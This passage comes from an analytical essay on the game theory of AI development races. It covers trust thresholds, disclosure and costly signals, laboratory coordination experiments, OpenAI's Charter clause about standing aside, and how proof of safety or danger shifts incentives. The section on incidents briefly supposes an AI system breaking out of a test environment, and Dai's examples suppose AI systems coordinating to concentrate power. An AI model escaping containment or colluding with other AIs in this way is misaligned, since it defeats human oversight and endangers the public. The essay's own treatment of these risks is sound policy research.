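They assume that a country would still arm if it saw an even chance that the other would hold back. In the AI example, this assumption fails above a danger of about 18%, because the trust threshold falls below one half. Developers could then hold back in equilibrium. But between 10% and 18%, small private doubts would make them race even though both preferred mutual restraint.

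### What "our model is safe" tells a rival

Aumann's argument applies to claims about alignment as well as to promises. A careful developer will say its model is safe because it believes so, and a careless one will say the same because customers, regulators and rivals like to hear it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60% chance that a developer is careful. Since both kinds of developer would make the claim, hearing it should leave the rival's estimate at 60%. If instead the developer passes an inspection that 90% of careful developers and only 20% of careless ones pass, the estimate should rise to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.08), or about 87%.

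In these models, a rival races because of doubt it already had. An unverifiable safety assurance leaves that doubt unchanged, so the models don't support the claim that such assurances push rivals to race.

### When silence is bad news

Verifiable claims work differently. Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may end up revealing it even if no law requires them to.

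Suppose that five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and that each can either publish its score with proof or say nothing. If all stay silent, outsiders assume that each has the average score, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The average of the silent ones is now 30, so the developer with 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the developer with 30 publishes. Outsiders can then infer from the last developer's silence that it has the lowest score, even though nobody forced it to disclose anything. Economists call this process unravelling.

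Unravelling can stop early for several reasons, most of which matter for AI:

- Publishing may be expensive, for example because the proof exposes trade secrets. If it costs the equivalent of 15 points, the developer with 30 no longer gains by publishing, because doing so raises outsiders' estimate only from 20 to 30. The worst two then stay silent together.
- A silent developer may have nothing to publish. Suppose there are five more developers with no scores at all, whom outsiders would put at 50 on average. The developers with 30 and 10 can hide among them, and outsiders will put a silent developer at about 41.
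- A developer may run many tests and publish only the best result. Outsiders can correct for this only if they know how many tests it ran.
- Outsiders may fail to draw the right conclusion from silence, or the developer may not want to look as safe as possible to every audience.

The second of these is probably the most serious for alignment. As long as no test can establish that an advanced model is aligned, a careful developer has no conclusive proof to publish, and outsiders can't tell its silence from a careless developer's. Unravelling should work better for simpler facts that every developer is certain to know, such as whether it has let outside inspectors in.

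### Costly signals

A developer that cannot prove it is careful can still signal it by doing something a careless developer would not want to copy. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) works out when such signals can build trust between states. Its central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The paper applies this to Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for example, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have been giving up soldiers it needed.

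*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model. A trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, while an untrustworthy player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting the other. Both kinds get 0 if neither side cooperates and −1 if they are exploited. In the first round, these payoffs are multiplied by a number that sets how much is at stake.

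Suppose that each player starts with 25% confidence that the other is trustworthy, and would treat cooperation in the first round as proof of it. Their expected payoffs over both rounds are then:

| First-round stakes, as a multiple of the second | Trustworthy player cooperates first / does not | Untrustworthy player cooperates first / does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 / 0.05 | 0.40 / 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.40 |
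| 2 | 0.00 / 0.50 | −0.50 / 1.00 |

At 0.2, the gesture carries so little risk that untrustworthy players make it too, planning to exploit the other side later. At 2, it is so risky that nobody makes it. The gesture separates the two types only at 0.8, where trustworthy players make it and untrustworthy ones do not.

Kydd argued that some suitable level of stakes exists however little the two sides trust each other. That is true with these payoffs, but the range of suitable stakes narrows quickly as trust falls. It runs from 0.5 to 1 at 25% trust, and only from 0.20 to 0.25 at 10%. Very distrustful developers would have to judge the size of the first step almost perfectly.

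To show that it is careful, a developer needs a signal that would cost a careless developer more. A large donation to safety research fails this test if a careless developer can afford it just as easily. Delaying a release while outsiders test the model works better. Both kinds of developer lose sales during the delay, but the careless one is more likely to have to fix something the testers find. A deposit that the developer forfeits if inspectors catch it breaking its commitments also works better, because a careless developer is more likely to lose it.

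A careful developer may still be unwilling to hold back. One that thinks itself the safest in the field may be especially keen to win, and would willingly pay for inspections to prove its safety. A rival that learns only that the developer is careful might therefore still expect it to race. To signal restraint, a developer has to give up something it would want in a race, such as computing power or part of its lead.

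### Stag hunts in the laboratory

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, 1990) reports experiments that tested whether people get stuck in this way. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a whole number from 1 to 7. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone in the group had chosen, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

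Nobody could gain by undercutting the others, so greed was not a reason to choose a low number. Even so, the lowest choice in every large group fell to 1 within a few rounds, and most students ended up choosing 1. When the experimenters put students in pairs that stayed together, most pairs reached 7. If a high number represents restraint, the results support the worry that developers who could trust each other in pairs might still race as a group. The game was harsher than a real race in one respect, because a single low choice ruined the result for everybody.

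*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested whether messages help players coordinate. Two players chose between a risky option, which gave each 1,000 points if both chose it and nothing otherwise, and a safe option, which always gave 800. Without messages, hardly any pairs earned 1,000 each. When one player could first announce a non-binding choice, about 53% of pairs did. When both could, about 91% did. With one-way messages, the announcer still did not know what the other player would do.

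Those results seem to favor cheap talk, but they do not test Aumann's argument, because a player who chose the safe option got 800 whatever the other did and so had no reason to mislead anyone. When experimenters later used a game that did give players such a reason, one-way written messages still produced a high rate of coordination on the better outcome, as long as players sent them before choosing. Aumann's logic therefore seems too pessimistic about how people behave in small games. In a different game, with an added cooperative option, Cooper and colleagues found that two-way messages did not always help.

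Stronger incentives do not necessarily make people bolder. Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, compared three games in which the risky option paid 45 cents if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. The safe option paid the following amounts:

| Game | If the other player took the risk | If the other player also played safe |
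|---|---|---|
| Large incentive | 35 cents | 40 cents |
| Medium incentive | 40 cents | 20 cents |
| Small incentive | 42 cents | 12 cents |

In all three games, a player needed to be 80% sure the other would cooperate before risking cooperation. The games differed in how much a player lost by choosing wrongly. Groups were more likely to settle on the safe option when this loss was larger, even though the reward for successful cooperation was the same.

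*Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* casts doubt on whether the size of the incentive was responsible. The three games also differed in the options' relative riskiness, meaning how widely each option's payoffs varied. In the later experiment, a larger incentive had no effect on how often people chose each option when relative riskiness stayed constant. Changing the relative riskiness while keeping the incentive constant sharply changed their choices. This fits Jervis's view that how much a player loses by being exploited matters most, and suggests that protecting developers who hold back might achieve more than promising them a bigger reward.

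Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory of costly signals on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played for up to $2 in the first round and up to $1 in the second. Each player was made trustworthy or untrustworthy by payoffs that a computer assigned. Players knew the odds that their partner was trustworthy, but not whether the partner actually was. As the theory predicts, cooperation was a better sign of trustworthiness when more was at stake. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

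But they cooperated much less than the theory predicts. When players had a two-in-three chance of meeting a trustworthy partner, the model predicted that every trustworthy pair would end up cooperating, but at most 54% did. At a one-in-three chance, between 60% and 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Many players were so suspicious that they reduced their own earnings. In one set of conditions, cooperating in the first round was worth an average of 91 cents and refusing was worth 65, yet some trustworthy players still refused.

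Yoder and Haynes think the direction of their results should hold for policymakers, since more experienced people ought to follow the logic at least as well as students do. They are less sure about the rates, because policymakers might respond to signals more rationally, so it would be wrong to apply these percentages to companies or governments. Reviewers of the wider literature have also concluded that failures to coordinate are the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory.

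The students also had an easier problem in one way, because the experimenters told them the payoffs, which AI developers have to guess. But companies and states have months to deliberate and can negotiate contracts and send inspectors, while most of these students had only a few minutes at a computer. The students also had far less to lose. Still, the experiments show that people can fail to cooperate even when everyone would gain from cooperating and nobody would gain from cheating.

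## What would proof of alignment do to the race?

Doubt can start a race, but proof that a system is aligned would not necessarily stop one. If a developer could prove to a rival how likely a system is to cause a catastrophe, the rival's response would depend on whose system the proof covered. Proof that one developer's system is safe may persuade the others to stand aside, but a method that makes everyone's systems safer makes winning more attractive to everyone.

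### When only one developer has the proof

In the earlier model, both developers had the same probability of catastrophe. Now suppose that A estimates its own probability at 20% and B can prove that its probability is a lower number, q. Catastrophe is still nine times as bad as winning is good, so let W be 1 and D be 9. Let L be 0.2, so A would mind B's safe victory much less than it would enjoy its own.

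If A wins the race, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9, or −1.0. If B wins, A's expected payoff is −0.2(1 − q) − 9q, or −0.2 − 8.8q. A gets one of these two payoffs if it races, depending on who wins, and always gets the second if it stands aside. A should therefore stand aside if the second payoff is higher, which is true when q is below 0.8/8.8, or about 9%.

At a q of 5%, for example, A gets −0.64 by standing aside and −0.82 by racing at even odds. Standing aside also lowers the danger to everyone else, from 12.5% (the average of 20% and 5%) to 5%. A's chance of winning doesn't affect the threshold, so a developer that is ahead has as much reason to stand aside as one that is behind.

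The threshold does depend on how much A would mind losing and how dangerous it thinks its own system is:

| A's own risk | B's risk must be below, if L = 0.2 | If L = 0.5 | If L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no level is low enough | no level is low enough | no level is low enough |
| 15% | 3% | A is indifferent even at zero | no level is low enough |
| 20% | 9% | 6% | A is indifferent even at zero |
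| 30% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
| 50% | 43% | 41% | 38% |

When L is 1, A dislikes B's victory as much as it would value its own. At a risk of 20%, A then expects −1 from its own victory and −1 from the victory of a perfectly safe B, so even perfect proof that B is safe leaves A indifferent between the two. L might be low between two companies with similar values. It probably isn't between the American and Chinese governments, so proof that would persuade one of those companies to slow down might not persuade either government.

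A's decision also depends on its estimate of its own risk. With L at 0.2, A will not stand aside even for a perfectly safe rival unless it puts its own risk above 12%. A company that considers itself the most careful in the field may never put its risk that high, however good its rival's evidence is.

If A stands aside, the race ends, but this differs from mutual restraint because B still builds. With a proven risk of 5%, B can expect +0.5 from building alone, so it will build regardless of what A does. If both would otherwise have held back, B's proof has raised the danger from zero to 5%.

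B's proof might also hold only if B isn't rushed. If B's risk is 5% when it can take its time but 15% in a race, A's payoff from racing drops from −0.82 to −1.26, which gives A a stronger reason not to race.

### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI has made a promise of this kind. Its Charter, which dates from April 2018 according to Willison (2026), commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project if that project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It explains the promise by the fear that late-stage development could become a race without time for adequate precautions.

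The clause's conditions match the calculation fairly well. A safety-conscious project has a low q, and OpenAI would lose little (a low L) if a project that shared its values won. Assistance could lower q further, since the leader would gain staff and computing power without having to hurry. But the Charter does not say how a project would show that it is safety-conscious or who would judge, and its example of a trigger concerns how soon the project might succeed, not how safely. This leaves OpenAI to decide whether the conditions are met, so a rival could not plan on its withdrawal.

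The clause's current status is unclear. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent kept control of a new for-profit company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), that company must publish the Charter, described there as the principles the company will use to pursue its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got", according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). In that statement, critics of the restructuring welcomed this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist, but said the clause would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, where it does not appear.

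Six months later, OpenAI issued new principles that omit the promise. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) concluded that the company will no longer step aside. In June, OpenAI (2026) said five core principles guide its work and linked to the new document. But the old Charter was still on its website in August, and the agreement with California requires OpenAI to publish it. OpenAI has therefore not withdrawn the promise, but it has given rivals little reason to rely on it.

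There is no public sign that OpenAI has applied the clause or that a rival has asked it to. The closest thing to a test was in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. *Google-backed Anthropic's CEO declines OpenAI's offer for merger* (Robson, 2023) reports that the board approached Anthropic about a merger and that Dario Amodei declined. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement" about the idea, Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Neither account connects the talks to the Charter. They took place during a leadership crisis, and there was no finding that Anthropic was close to AGI.

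OpenAI's leaders now argue against leaving the field to one developer. Altman wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that the only solution is "for no one to have the ring", as Euronews reported. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defended commercial competition partly because it helps prevent a concentration of power. In the model, this is a claim that L is large whoever wins. A proof of alignment would not remove this concern, because a system that reliably does what its developer intends gives that developer all the more power.

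### When the proof is a method that everyone can use

Suppose instead that researchers find a way to build aligned systems, publish it, and show that it cuts the danger from 20% to 5% for anyone who uses it. A developer's expected payoff from building alone then rises from −1.0 to +0.5. This turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which trusting rivals to hold back is no longer enough to make a developer hold back too.

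If the developers were already racing, the discovery cuts the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5% and raises each developer's expected payoff from −1.8 to −0.45. Only developers that would otherwise have held back are worse off, since their danger rises from zero to 5%. The two effects balance when the chance that the developers would have held back is 75%, because the remaining 25% chance of a race at 20% danger also comes to 5%. A method that cuts the danger this much therefore makes catastrophe more likely only if the chance of mutual restraint was above 75%, and nobody following the industry in 2026 could reasonably have put it that high.

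A smaller improvement looks less attractive by the same calculation. If the danger falls from 20% to 9%, developers that would have trusted each other enough to stop race at that lower danger instead, and the break-even chance of restraint drops from 75% to 55%. A fall to 12% leaves the assurance game in place, but the trust needed to hold back rises from 0.44 to 0.81. For developers that trust each other, the worst improvement is one that leaves the danger just below the crossover p*, where it is still nearly 10% and nobody has a reason to wait.

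All this assumes that developers use the method. If it takes time, a developer in a hurry may skip it. Suppose that L is 1, that a developer using the method against a rival that skips it has only a 20% chance of winning, and that the odds are otherwise even. The payoffs are then:

| | B uses the method | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A uses the method | −0.45, −0.45 | −1.98, −1.08 |
| A skips it | −1.08, −1.98 | −1.80, −1.80 |

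This is another assurance game, about safety instead of speed, so developers would need both the published method and evidence that their rivals are using it. Such evidence would change what they do, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma over whether to build at all.

### When developers spend safety on speed

In the calculations so far, the danger is a fixed number. But developers can choose how fast to go, and a method that makes each step safer may encourage them to take more steps, as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe warn in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), a formal model of risky technology races, that better safety technology does not necessarily make a race safer, because competitors can use some of the gain to compete harder.

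A simple contest shows how far this could go. Suppose that A's chance of winning is its share of the two developers' combined speed, and that each system's risk is proportional to its developer's speed. W and L are 1 and D is 9. When both go equally fast with risk p, going 1% faster raises A's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth 2(1 − p), so A's expected payoff rises by 0.005(1 − p). But in the half of cases where A wins, its system's risk is now higher by 1% of p. Turning a victory into a catastrophe lowers A's payoff by 10, so the added risk reduces its expected payoff by 0.05p. The gain and the loss are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9%.

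In this calculation, the danger doesn't depend on how much risk a given speed brings. If a new method halves that risk, both developers go twice as fast, so superintelligence arrives sooner and the danger is still 9%.

Faster development cancels the whole safety gain only because nothing else in the model limits speed. If a shortage of chips kept both developers from going more than 50% faster, the danger would fall to about 7%. Computing power and electricity do limit real frontier developers, so part of any safety gain would probably remain. Estimating how much would require evidence from outside the model.

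Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful answer, that faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because in their model systems below the safety threshold carry no risk. Developers can therefore speed up as the threshold rises and stay safe, whereas in the contest every increase in speed adds some danger. For their answer to hold, developers need a way to find the threshold as well as a way to raise it.

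### What else a safety test might reveal

To convince a rival that its system is safe, a developer may have to let outsiders examine the system, and they may learn how capable it is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that knowledge about capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

In their model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The probability that the winner's system avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while at 1 it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

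Suppose two teams with complete enmity have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.3, and both know these figures. If the stronger team takes every precaution, its score is 0.6, and the weaker team can beat that by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7. To be sure of staying ahead, the stronger team has to cut its safety to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.3. The weaker team could only match that score by abandoning safety altogether. With the stronger team's safety at 0.3, the race ends with a 70% chance of disaster.

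Had neither team known its position, a small cut in safety would have bought only a slightly better chance of winning. Suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. Solving the model for different levels of knowledge gives these results:

| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Neither its own capability nor its rival's | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% |
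| Both capabilities | 42% |

Knowing its own capability makes things worse because a team that learns it is weak makes up for this by taking fewer precautions.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption of complete enmity. In the example where A stood aside for B, defeat was 1.2 worse for A than victory and catastrophe was 10 worse, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.12. With enmity that low, the chance of disaster when both capabilities are known falls from 42% to 6%.

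Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a more mixed conclusion in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), which also compares unknown, private and public capabilities. They found that disclosure raises the risk when it shows that rivals are close together and lowers it when it shows that one is far ahead. Both effects also exist in the older model by Armstrong and his co-authors, where a leader with complete enmity takes every precaution once its lead reaches 1. That model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Emery-Xu and his co-authors let this trade-off vary, and found that disclosure is more likely to help when even a small increase in safety requires a large sacrifice of performance.

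Both models also leave out the possibility that a team might stop. In the models of trust, information helps because it lets developers that would rather hold back recognise each other. Teams that have to race can use it only to decide how recklessly to race. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019) point out in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* also cannot adapt to each other during the race.

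Developers still have reason to share their safety evidence. According to Han and colleagues, Bostrom later argued that openness about safety measures is plausibly good in both the short and the long term, while openness about capabilities could intensify the competition. An inspector could provide openness about safety while revealing less about capabilities by telling rivals only whether a system had passed and keeping its scores on capability tests confidential. Some leakage is probably unavoidable, since rivals can learn something about a system's power from which tests it needed.

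### When the proof covers only some of the dangers

A proof might be correct and still leave out important dangers. Wei Dai (2025) argued in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that solving safety problems can do harm in this case. Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to deploy a system, or let others deploy it, while a legible problem is unsolved. A problem is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, and leaders may well deploy a system that still has it.

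Solving the legible problems therefore removes the reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner and researchers have less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

When asked for examples of legible problems, Dai named helping terrorists to build biological weapons and expressing a wish for human extinction, which most AI companies would not tolerate in a product. Hidden problems are harder to illustrate, because most readers will not recognise a good example as a real problem, but Dai's follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), lists several. For example, advanced AI systems might coordinate so well that wealth and power become concentrated, or they might be bad at philosophy and lead people into disastrous errors. A test of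 whether a system does what its developer intends would not necessarily reveal either problem.

Dai applied the argument to proof of alignment. In a reply to a reader, he criticised campaigners who base their whole case for a halt on the danger of misaligned AI taking over. If somebody then made a breakthrough in alignment, he argued, the public would see no reason to hold back, although many hidden problems would still be unsolved.

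Suppose that visible problems carry a 15% chance of catastrophe and hidden ones 6%, for a total of about 20%. Leaders who see only the visible problems put the risk at 15%, above the 10% crossover, so they hold back if they trust their rivals. If the visible problems are solved, these leaders see no danger, so they build and run the 6% risk they don't know about. But if they would have built anyway, solving the visible problems cuts the risk from 20% to 6%. Solving them therefore increases the overall risk only if the leaders were more than 70% likely to hold back. If the hidden problems also carried a 15% chance of catastrophe, that threshold would be 46%.

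Most objections to Dai's post amount to the claim that the real chance is far lower. One reader called the idea that leaders will stop when they see an unsolved problem "the halt assumption", and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself MechaHitler. Another expected that even if somebody clearly demonstrated a 20% chance of catastrophe, "competitive pressure would lead them to deploy such a system anyway". A third used the example of a model specification, the document in which a company sets out how its AI should behave. This reader argued that Anthropic would hardly delay a system because its specification was mediocre, so improving the document makes the system better without speeding up its release.

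Dai replied that the argument still applies if one replaces "legible" problems with those that are likely to stop a deployment. The narrower argument is valid, but it applies to few problems if the sceptical readers are right that unsolved problems rarely stop a deployment.

Other replies accepted that leaders might wait but disputed the consequences. Dai himself set out one objection, which he attributed to Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback. Work on a visible problem, such as aligning today's models, may teach researchers how to solve a less visible one, such as aligning much more capable systems. One reader added that problems are usually easiest to solve once they are visible, because researchers can then experiment on them. Another feared the opposite, that training on human feedback makes a system look better behaved while making its hidden problems worse.

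If that last reader is right, a safety test could lead both the developer and its rivals to underestimate the danger. A might then stand aside for a system that it would have raced to beat had it known the real risk. A certificate that states which dangers the inspectors did and did not examine would make this mistake less likely for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

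## What would proof of danger do to the race?

Evidence that the technology is dangerous no matter who builds it raises every developer's estimate of p, the probability of catastrophe, including the leader's. Once p passes the crossover p*, the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. Any further rise in p lowers r*, the trust a developer needs in its rival before it holds back.

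### How one incident could change the game

Suppose a developer doesn't know how hard advanced AI is to control. It sees a 10% chance that control is hard, in which case p is 40%, and a 90% chance that control is easy, in which case p is 2%. Its average estimate of p is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2%, or 5.8%. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 10%, so the developer races whatever its rival does.

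Then an AI system breaks out of a test environment. Suppose that such an incident is four times as likely if control is hard as if it is easy. The odds that control is hard then rise fourfold, from 1 to 9 to 4 to 9, which is a probability of about 31%. The average estimate of p rises to 13.7%, and the developer should now hold back if it is at least 70% sure that its rival will too. Further incidents of the same kind would have these effects:

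| Incidents so far | Chance that control is hard | Average p | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.8% | no amount is enough |
| 1 | 31% | 13.7% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 64% | 26.3% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 88% | 35.3% | 0.20 |

The table treats each incident as independent evidence. Three break-outs through the same faulty piece of software would count for little more than one.

An incident would change the developer's decision only if it were at least 2.4 times as likely when control is hard as when it is easy, because weaker evidence would not raise p above 10%. The effect can also wear off. If the yearly chance of an incident is 40% when control is hard and 10% when it is easy, two years without another incident bring p back down to 8.3%, and the developer races again.

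### Whether rivals draw the same conclusion

Two developers will both stop racing only if both their estimates of p pass the crossover. Suppose A considers the incident four times as likely if control is hard, but B considers it only twice as likely. B's estimate of p rises to 8.9%, just short of the crossover, so B keeps racing. If A knows this, A races too, even though its own estimate is 13.7%.

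Each developer also has to know how the other has read the evidence. An estimate of 13.7% lies in the range, from 10% to about 18%, where small private doubts can make both sides race even though both prefer mutual restraint. A public incident that everyone discusses is therefore more useful than a laboratory result that each company receives privately. A second incident would also help by moving both developers' estimates out of that range.

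Finally, developers have to blame the technology rather than each other. If A thinks the incident happened because B is careless, A learns little about its own systems and a good deal about what would happen if B won. Suppose A puts the danger at 15% whichever of them wins. To hold back, A then needs to be 63% sure that B will too. If an incident at B's laboratory persuades A that B's danger is 40% while its own is still 15%, it needs to be 79% sure. The incident makes restraint harder rather than easier, because letting B race alone now looks much worse.

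This reading fits the usual case for racing, which *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up as the belief that if we don't build it, they will, and "that would be worse". A frightening accident at a rival's laboratory seems to confirm that belief.

### When holding back is best whatever rivals do

If a loser's misaligned system is always fatal too, a developer does best to hold back once p exceeds about 11%, whatever its rival does. The threshold is higher if the winner's system might be able to contain the loser's.

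Let s be the chance that a loser's misaligned system causes a catastrophe even though the winner's system is aligned. If the winner's system is aligned, a developer that enters the race against a rival gains W on average, but the added danger reduces its expected payoff by psD. The developer should stay out if ps is greater than W/D, which is one ninth with the figures used here. If s is 50%, p has to exceed 22%, and if s is 10%, no value of p is high enough. After the single incident in the example, s would have to be above 81% for the developer to stay out.

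Evidence that AI is hard to align would therefore not be enough to make restraint the best choice for developers that don't trust their rivals. They would also need evidence that the winner's system could not contain the damage if a rival's system failed.

Danger can also have a greater effect when developers can adjust their speed. In the simplified case from Fudenberg and Koh's model, where profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race, keeping pace with the safety threshold becomes worthwhile once the yearly risk of disaster passes 5%. If that 10% combines a 20% gain from a firm's own racing with a 10% loss from its rival's, racing for ever stops being an equilibrium once the risk passes 10%, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 5% and 10%, the firms may either race for ever or keep pace with the threshold.

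Greater danger also reduces the need for inspection in this model. When firms can hide new AI systems for a time, they can sustain pacing at intermediate risk only if that time is short enough, but at high risk they can sustain it however long the systems stay hidden. If systems can stay hidden, though, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk, so even high risk does not guarantee pacing.

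*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that the leader may be willing to pause at a lower level of danger than its rival. The paper assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe from racing and varies how bad losing control would be. When the harm is great enough, both countries pause whatever the other does, which the paper calls "Safe Harmony". At some lower levels of harm, the leader prefers to pause but the country behind keeps racing, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. This differs from the simple model, where the weaker side had less reason to race.

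### Does the danger have to be precisely known?

Developers might all accept that AI becomes uncontrollable beyond some level of capability but not know what that level is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) used a game to test how much this kind of uncertainty matters. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the players, and they argue that the results apply to other dangerous thresholds.

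The experiment put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could give the group up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group gave too few chips, each member lost about €15. The students first proposed a target and announced how much they would give, but nothing bound them to it. Ten groups played under each of four conditions:

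| What the students knew | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips given |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss of €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| Threshold of 150 chips, loss between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200 chips, loss of €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Threshold and loss both uncertain | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, but uncertainty about the threshold ruined cooperation because it turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others give 135, a student who supplies the last 15 chips pays €6 and avoids a €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range cuts the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the student who buys it, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays, so a student who buys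 a €1 chip can expect to lose money, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group as a whole.

By the same arithmetic, a €1 chip is worth buying if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction with 500 students, again in groups of ten and with ten groups per condition:

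| Possible threshold | Groups that gave enough to be sure of avoiding the loss | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was ten chips wider, no group succeeded. Nobody enforced the pledges in any condition, but nearly everyone kept them when the threshold was certain, because breaking them would have been against their own interest.

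A warning that arrives late may still help. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave groups of six people ten rounds to avoid a loss by raising enough money to reach a threshold, which could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning clearly raised contributions. If the threshold had been $120, 70% of the groups with the narrower warning would have avoided the loss, compared with 30% of those with no warning and 90% of those that knew the threshold from the start. With only ten groups per condition, the gap between 70% and 30% could have been due to chance.

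AI developers face a similar problem if they advance in small steps. Suppose each step gains a developer a tenth of W, and the point of no return is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next hundred steps. The next step carries a 1% risk of losing 9W, an expected loss of 0.09W, so the developer takes it. The developer ignores its rival's equal expected loss, which means the step leaves the two worse off overall, on average. If both knew the danger lay within the next ten steps, each would expect to lose 0.9W from the next step, and neither would take it.

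In the chip game, a generous student could make up for a mean one, but a careful AI developer can't make up for a rival that crosses the danger threshold. Still, the experiments suggest that evidence that systems escape their developers' control above a specific, measurable level of capability would probably help more than another general demonstration that AI is dangerous, even an alarming one.

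There is also evidence that people in a race don't respond much to greater danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* varied the maximum risk that unsafe players would lose their winnings. Raising it from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players chose unsafe development. Their opponent's previous move predicted their choices better. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment doesn't test fear of a shared catastrophe. But it suggests that learning the danger is greater won't necessarily make people more cautious when they see a rival speeding up.

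### The ozone hole

Governments have sometimes acted together before anyone knew exactly what the danger was. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, they agreed to cooperate on ozone layer research but set no limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals scientists suspected of destroying the layer. Two years later, after the discovery of a hole in the layer over Antarctica, they added controls in the Montreal Protocol, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

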